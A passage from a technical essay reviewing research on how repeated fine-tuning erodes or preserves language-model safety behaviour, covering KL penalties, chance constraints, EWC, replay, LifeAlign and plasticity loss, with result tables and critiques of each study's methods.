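Even a penalty measured on the right prompts usually limits only the average change across them. Suppose a model refuses each of 100 harmful prompts with probability 0.90, and training may lower the log-probability of refusing by at most 0.1 nats on average. Training could reach that limit by lowering the probability of refusal to 0.81 on every prompt. It could also reach it by leaving 95 prompts unchanged and lowering the other five by 2 nats each, which reduces their probability of refusal to 0.12.

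Gains on the easy prompts can hide even larger losses on the others. If the probability of refusal on each of the 95 easy prompts rises from 0.90 to 0.99, each gains about 0.095 nats. The other five can then lose 3.8 nats each without exceeding the limit, which lowers their probability of refusal to 2%.

Averaging over tokens has a similar effect. A model that complies where it used to refuse may produce a different first word and then continue much as the old model would have from that word. If the first token contributes 2.65 nats and the other 199 contribute none, the average is only 0.013 nats per token. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) therefore concentrates the KL penalty on tokens that matter for safety and leaves the rest of the response freer to change.

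Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, propose limiting how many prompts get worse instead of how much they get worse on average. Their chance constraint requires that

share of safety examples whose loss rises by more than τ ≤ α.

With τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the loss may rise by more than 0.1 nats on at most 5% of the examples. Counting violations gives no gradient, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace each example's contribution to the count with the larger of 0 and 1 + 10·(Δ − 0.1), where Δ is the rise in that example's loss. The average of these values is never less than the fraction of violations, so keeping it below 0.05 satisfies the constraint. The trainer uses the ordinary gradient while there is no risk of exceeding the limit, and otherwise makes the smallest correction that stays within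 it.

At these settings, though, 1 + 10·(Δ − 0.1) equals 10Δ. The constraint used in training requires the average loss, counting only examples that got worse, to stay below 0.005 nats. This prevents easy prompts from compensating for hard ones. It is also very strict, since the uniform loss of 0.1 nats in the even-handed example above would exceed the limit twentyfold. But it still limits only an average, and every example that gets worse has the same influence on the correction, however badly it has failed. Some of the method's success may therefore come from strictness alone.

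The experiments used two Qwen 3.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B, each given an extra round of safety training before the new task. The table shows results, in percentages, for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model after training on school mathematics mixed with harmful examples. SafeGrad removes conflicts between the task gradient and the gradient of a KL penalty on safety data. AsFT penalises updates that depart from a direction associated with safety training.

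| Method | Harmful answers, 5% harmful data | Maths score, 5% harmful data | Harmful answers, 50% harmful data | Maths score, 50% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, before the task | 35.0 | 17.0 | 35.0 | 17.0 |
| Plain SFT | 47.0 | 66.5 | 63.7 | 63.3 |
| SafeGrad | 41.5 | 62.3 | 49.5 | 54.2 |
| AsFT | 36.7 | 15.3 | 34.8 | 13.8 |
| Chance constraint | 38.6 | 39.5 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

The chance constraint kept the model about as safe as its reference while letting it learn some mathematics, which AsFT did not. It reduced accuracy little or not at all on film reviews and news classification, but the loss was large in mathematics. With 5% harmful data, SafeGrad's rate of harmful answers was three points higher than the chance constraint's, and its mathematics score was 23 points higher. Entesari and Fazlyab argue that the fair comparison is among methods that keep harm at the reference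 level, which is reasonable if that level is the right target.

The reference models here probably weren't safe. They gave harmful answers to 35%, 55% and 79% of the test prompts, according to the classifier that scored them. After the extra safety training, the rate rose from 43% to 55% for the larger Qwen model and from 55% to 79% for Llama. The chance constraint kept Llama's rate between 78% and 79% on all three tasks, almost the same as its reference model's.

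## What accumulates over many rounds of training?

Most experiments so far have had one or two stages of training. A deployed model may go through dozens as its developers fix safety problems, add tools and adjust its tone. A loss of one point per stage is hard to notice in any single test, but it adds up to thirty points after thirty stages.

### Penalties that pile up

Huszár's consistent version of elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds up each weight's importance across all earlier stages. Suppose the best value for a certain weight is 0 in every past stage and 1 in the new stage, and the weight is equally important in all of them. The weight settles at 0.5 after one past stage, 0.1 after nine, and 0.01 after 99. This is correct under Bayes' rule, because a hundred equally informative datasets should count equally. But it means the model learns less from each new dataset, which is a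 problem for a developer who cares most about the newest one.

Discounting the old importances helps. If they shrink by 10% at every stage, their total never exceeds ten times that of a single stage, so the weight always reaches at least 0.09. But the oldest abilities gradually lose their protection.

KL penalties also add up if a developer penalises distance from every past model. Ten penalties with β = 0.1 act like one with β = 1. If all ten models give a response a probability of 0.001, a reward of 1 raises that probability only to about 0.003, compared with 0.96 under a single penalty with β = 0.1.

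Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024) tested an accumulating penalty on a language model in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*. They trained Llama 2 7B on one book after another, using LoRA on its last attention layer, and used the approximate posterior from each stage as the prior for the next. Without the penalty, the model soon got worse at predicting held-out text from the first book. The penalty kept the loss low on earlier books and on average across all the books so far. But their curves cover only four stages, too few to show whether the penalty eventually stops the model from learning.

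### Small steps in the same direction

If the reference model changes at every stage, each penalty replaces the last, so the penalties don't accumulate. But the model may drift, and this can be hard to see from one stage to the next.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful prompt 99% of the time, and each of ten training stages cuts the odds of refusal by a third. Each stage's model has a KL divergence of at most 0.02 nats from its predecessor, and the ten divergences add up to less than 0.08 nats. The final model refuses only 63% of the time, and its divergence from the first is 1.04 nats. Because the total divergence can exceed the sum of the steps, a developer who compares each model only with its predecessor could miss most of the change. An easy precaution is to keep an early model for measurement, even if no training penalty uses it.

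### Two preference objectives in both orders

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) ran DPO twice in a row on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, with LoRA and β = 0.3. They used the model at the start of each stage as that stage's reference, but scored every result against the original chat model. They measured accuracy as the share of held-out preference pairs on which a model favours the better response more strongly than the original did, so the original scores 50%.

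They took one pair of objectives from each of four datasets and trained on each pair in both orders. The pairs were harmlessness and helpfulness from both HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, verbosity and coherence from HelpSteer2, and instruction following and honesty from UltraFeedback.

| Accuracy, in % | First objective, after stage 1 | First objective, after stage 2 | Second objective, after stage 1 | Second objective, after stage 2 |
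|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, then helpful | 67.0 | 61.4 | 38.1 | 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF: helpful, then harmless | 66.1 | 55.4 | 41.1 | 59.7 |
| HelpSteer2: verbose, then coherent | 86.1 | 80.1 | 51.2 | 59.8 |
| HelpSteer2: coherent, then verbose | 66.0 | 57.0 | 45.3 | 83.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, then helpful | 95.6 | 95.9 | 51.4 | 58.7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, then harmless | 67.3 | 57.4 | 73.5 | 95.4 |
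| UltraFeedback: instructions, then honesty | 85.1 | 87.8 | 84.3 | 86.0 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instructions | 82.4 | 84.1 | 85.8 | 87.9 |

Forgetting depended strongly on how the two objectives were related. On HH-RLHF, training for harmlessness made the model less helpful than the original, and training for helpfulness made it less harmless. The second stage therefore undid part of what the model had learned in the first. On UltraFeedback, training on either objective taught the model most of the other, and the model forgot nothing.

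The strength of the training signal probably mattered as well. Many of the harmlessness examples in PKU-SafeRLHF pair a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer, and the model learned to prefer the refusal so firmly that helpfulness training did not undo it. Helpfulness has a much weaker signal in that dataset, and harmlessness training lowered it by ten points. Comparisons between datasets are less certain than comparisons between training orders, because an UltraFeedback stage had 875 updates, an HH-RLHF stage about 281 and a HelpSteer2 stage about 60. Each result also comes from one random seed.

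Averages hid some of the forgetting. When training began with PKU-SafeRLHF's helpfulness data, the average helpfulness margin over the original model doubled during the later harmlessness training, but helpfulness accuracy fell by ten points. The margin must have grown a great deal on some pairs while more pairs fell below the original model.

To see which pairs changed, Bhandari and colleagues sorted them by how strongly the model preferred the better response after the first stage. When the model trained on HH-RLHF's helpfulness data and then its harmlessness data, the quarter with the strongest preferences lost the most, and the weakest quarter hardly changed. On UltraFeedback, the strongest quarter gained the most. A developer who spot-checks only borderline cases could therefore miss the largest changes in either direction.

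They also looked for direct conflict by comparing the gradients of the two objectives during the second stage. The gradients were nearly orthogonal in all eight runs (cosines between −0.007 and 0.028), so they concluded that direct conflict was probably not the main cause of forgetting. I doubt this test could have detected conflict, because it failed to detect cooperation on UltraFeedback, where each objective clearly helps the other but the cosines were also about zero.

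The study also doesn't show how much the moving reference helped, because it included no runs with the original model as the reference in both stages.

### Six preference tasks in a row

In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on six preference datasets in turn, covering general instructions, human-like answers, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness. For each task, they ran SFT and then preference training. Their method replays stored examples from earlier tasks and adds two components to this replay.

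One is a change to the DPO loss:

loss = −(1 − σ(r))² · log σ(r),

where r is β times the amount by which the model favours the better response more than the reference does. The squared factor makes training ease off on pairs that the model already ranks well, which should include most of the replayed ones. At r = 4, the gradient is about a thousandth of DPO's. Li and colleagues say that the factor stays close to 1 for new pairs, but a new pair starts at r = 0, where the factor is 0.25 and the gradient is about 60% of DPO's. So the change also slows new learning a little. Gorbatovski and colleagues, who reset the reference to stop DPO's gradient from fading, would presumably have wanted the opposite.

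The other addition edits the weight changes after each task.

1. Break each LoRA update into its component directions and keep the strongest ones, which together hold 90% of its squared size.
2. Find the part of the update that lies along the updates from earlier tasks, and halve it.
3. Add the result to the model and store it for comparison with later tasks.

Li and colleagues call the overlapping part a conflict, but an update can also overlap with an earlier one because both move the weights in the same direction. In that case, halving the overlapping part weakens a change that the tasks share.

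A judge model scored the answers out of 100. The table gives the average score over all six tasks at the end of training, and the backward transfer, where negative values mean forgetting.

| Method | Final score | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training in sequence | 39.7 | −9.2 |
| Separate prompts for tasks (L2P) | 34.0 | +3.3 |
| EWC | 46.2 | −11.8 |
| Replay | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| LifeAlign | 57.4 | +1.3 |
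| All tasks together | 57.0 | – |

LifeAlign did about as well as training on all the tasks together, which is the best result one could expect. Its final score fell to 55.6 without the changed loss and to 51.8 without the weight editing, so the editing contributed more.

L2P learned little and so had little to forget, which gave it the best backward transfer but the worst final score. EWC seems to forget more than plain training because it had learned more, and it still finishes six points higher. Li and colleagues fixed EWC's penalty strength at 0.1, and tuning it might have improved the result.

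The advantage over ordinary replay was smaller on other models. LifeAlign scored 60.8 against 57.3 on Llama 3.1 8B, and 60.1 against 59.4 on Mistral 7B. LifeAlign also kept its advantage when the tasks came in reverse order, with a backward transfer of +0.5 against −3.4 for replay. Six tasks is still a short sequence compared with the training a deployed model goes through over its lifetime.

### Where the old skill goes

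After many stages, a low score on an old task may mean that the model has lost the skill or only that it has stopped using it. Kim and colleagues studied this distinction over sequences of 5 to 15 classification tasks. They computed forgetting and new-task gain from the model's own outputs, from a new classifier trained on its frozen inner layers, and from how cleanly those layers separate the classes without a classifier. Their plain fine-tuned models recovered much of their accuracy when they retrained only the last layer.

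The outputs suggested catastrophic forgetting, but the new classifier showed almost none. Separation between the classes had declined, but much less than the outputs implied.

Retraining the last layer was most effective on models that had already used replay or distillation (imitating an earlier model's outputs). Three such methods had an average accuracy of about 41% before this retraining and 94% to 96% after it, which closed nearly all of the gap to training on every task together. After plain fine-tuning, retraining the last layer closed only three quarters of the gap. The remaining gap was almost zero on TACRED and about 44 points on FewRel, both datasets of relations between named things, so some of the forgetting had reached the inner layers.

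Kim and colleagues also tried a more practical version on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They retrained the last layer once per checkpoint instead of before each test, using about one stored example per class, and accuracy rose by 23.8 points on average. This takes little compute, so a developer with a long history of updates could try it before retraining the whole model, though nobody has shown that it works for something like a lost habit of refusing.

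Gains on new tasks can be misleading in the same way. For one small model on TACRED, the measured gain from a new task was 94.4 points, but it was only 4.9 when measured with a retrained last layer both before and after the stage. Nearly all the apparent learning was the model starting to use labels it had never needed before.

In the inner layers, more stable models generally learned less. The correlation between backward transfer and new-task gain averaged −0.74 and was negative in all 150 combinations of model and measure. Part of this correlation arises because the two formulas share a term with opposite signs. Even if the three scores in the formulas varied independently with equal variance, the correlation would be −0.5. The trade-off is probably real, but weaker than −0.74 suggests.

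### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning anything new, even when no penalty limits how much it changes. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It is separate from forgetting, since a network might have either problem without the other.

The first reports of plasticity loss are more than two decades old, according to *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026). In 2017, Achille and colleagues showed that a network trained first on blurred photographs later learned the sharp versions less well. Others then found similar losses in reinforcement learning and in long sequences of tasks, where they sometimes appeared only after a great many tasks. Suggested causes include units that always output zero, very large weights and internal features that become too alike, but none of these explains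 every case.

A newly initialised network learns well, which suggested a remedy to Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*. They add a pull towards the random weights the network had before any training:

loss = loss on current task + λ · Σ (θ_i − θ_initial,i)².

On five sequences of image tasks, one of them 500 tasks long, this method was more consistent than the others tested at preserving the ability to learn. Pulling the weights towards zero instead was less effective.

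Kumar and colleagues' penalty also uses a fixed reference, but it affects learning differently from a KL penalty. A KL penalty penalizes differences between the model's answers and those of a trained model, so it directly discourages new answers. Kumar and colleagues' penalty instead pulls the weights toward those of the initial network, which has no useful answers to preserve. It mostly moves weights that the current task doesn't need, returning them to a state from which they can learn again.

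Those idle weights may be the ones that store an old skill. EWC would hold them in place, while Kumar and colleagues' penalty slowly erases them. Their penalty gains plasticity partly by giving up stability, so its benefits are not a reason to keep a chat model close to its reference. A penalty on distance from pretrained weights falls between the two, since it might keep the model as teachable as it was after pretraining while slowing learning in the current stage.

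Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested whether language models have the problem. They trained each of eight models, with 5 million to 314 million non-embedding parameters, on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

Training on other languages at first helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but later made it harder. The two smallest models got worse at learning from the first cycle onwards, while the 83-million-parameter model got worse only after the seventh. Doubling a model's parameters less than doubles the training it can take before the decline begins. The decline also appeared when the mixture of languages never changed, so it doesn't require abrupt switches between tasks.

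Seven cycles total 280 billion tokens, or about 3,400 for each of that model's parameters. A typical round of fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that, so dozens of ordinary updates probably won't exhaust a large model's ability to learn. The result is more worrying for small models that developers pretrain on many times as much text.

### Choosing a teachable base model

Developers can also influence plasticity before the first fine-tuning stage. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* examines weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, usually with a strength of 0.1. The researchers pretrained models at several strengths and fine-tuned each on six reasoning datasets. They then compared the strength that gave the best pretraining loss with the one that gave the best results after fine-tuning.

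| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the first four rows, raising the decay above 0.1 also improved pretraining, so a better base model may account for some of the later gain. The last row is better evidence because raising the decay from 0.1 to 0.3 made the pretraining loss slightly worse (2.621 against 2.609), yet the model did noticeably better after fine-tuning. Even with a decay of 1.0, which gave a pretraining loss of 2.706, the fine-tuned model did better than with the default.

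The models that learned more during fine-tuning sometimes also lost more on five general benchmarks. The paper says that weight decay doesn't seem to affect general ability before fine-tuning, but its figures for the longer-trained OLMo model are 61% at a decay of 0.1, 60% at 0.3 and 56% at 1.0. A moderate increase in weight decay therefore seems to reduce general ability only slightly, while a large increase seems to reduce it more.

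It isn't clear why weight decay helps. With more decay, the model's internal features separated topics and sentiments more cleanly, and some of its attention matrices became simpler. Kumar and colleagues worried that pulling weights towards zero would simplify a network too much and make it harder to train, so the right amount probably depends on the network. These experiments had only one fine-tuning stage, so they don't show whether the advantage lasts through many.

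### When the old behaviour is now wrong

All these measures of forgetting treat the old behaviour as correct. Suppose a chat model refuses every question about drug interactions, and its developers decide it should answer them. If refusals on those prompts fall from 95% to 5%, the update has worked, but backward transfer records a loss of 90 points. The developers need to split the old tests into behaviours to keep and behaviours to remove, and score the two groups separately.

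In their survey, Chen and colleagues similarly argue that when preferences change over time, training has to reweight old preferences that compete with new ones, instead of treating all of them as equally reusable.

The Bayesian argument for carrying each posterior forward also fails here. Duffield and colleagues note that exact Bayesian updating treats all data alike, whatever order it came in. Given 9,000 old refusals and 1,000 new answers to the same kind of question, it yields a model that refuses about 90% of the time. It can't account for a changed rule unless someone builds the change into the model or removes the old data.

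A KL penalty against the old model slows the revision, and if later stages keep that model as the reference, they can bring the old refusals back, as the friendly-tone stage did in the earlier example. Updating the reference after the revision avoids this. EWC also resists the revision, because it keeps protecting the weights behind the old refusals. A developer who stored each stage's importance values separately could drop the outdated ones, but this is impossible in the version of EWC that keeps only a running total.

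Replay does harm if nobody updates the stored examples. If 5% of the training examples for these questions are old refusals, a model that fits the data perfectly will refuse 5% of the time. A-GEM is worse, because it treats the wanted change as damage and removes that part of the update. LifeAlign's loss would also work against the revision, since the model would now rank the old pairs the "wrong" way round and so would be trained on them at full strength again. But people can read the stored examples and delete or rewrite the outdated refusals, which is much harder to do with a penalty on weights.

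There is little direct evidence on this. Bhandari and colleagues found no HH-RLHF pairs whose labels flipped between objectives, so the conflicts they studied were not contradictions. Some of Kumar and colleagues' tasks did contradict earlier ones by giving the same images new random labels each time, but the study measured only how well the network learned the new labels. The closest case in a language model is the swapped arithmetic operators, where a KL penalty on the new prompts completely prevented the revision.

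A change to a refusal policy also has to stay narrow. A model newly allowed to explain which medicines are dangerous together should still refuse to help someone poison a relative. The old model is a good reference only for the second kind of request. Developers could therefore apply the KL penalty only to neighbouring prompts where the policy hasn't changed, much as Soligo and colleagues did to keep bad medical advice from spreading. That requires sorting the old safety examples by the rule behind each refusal, which is far easier if someone recorded the rule at the time.
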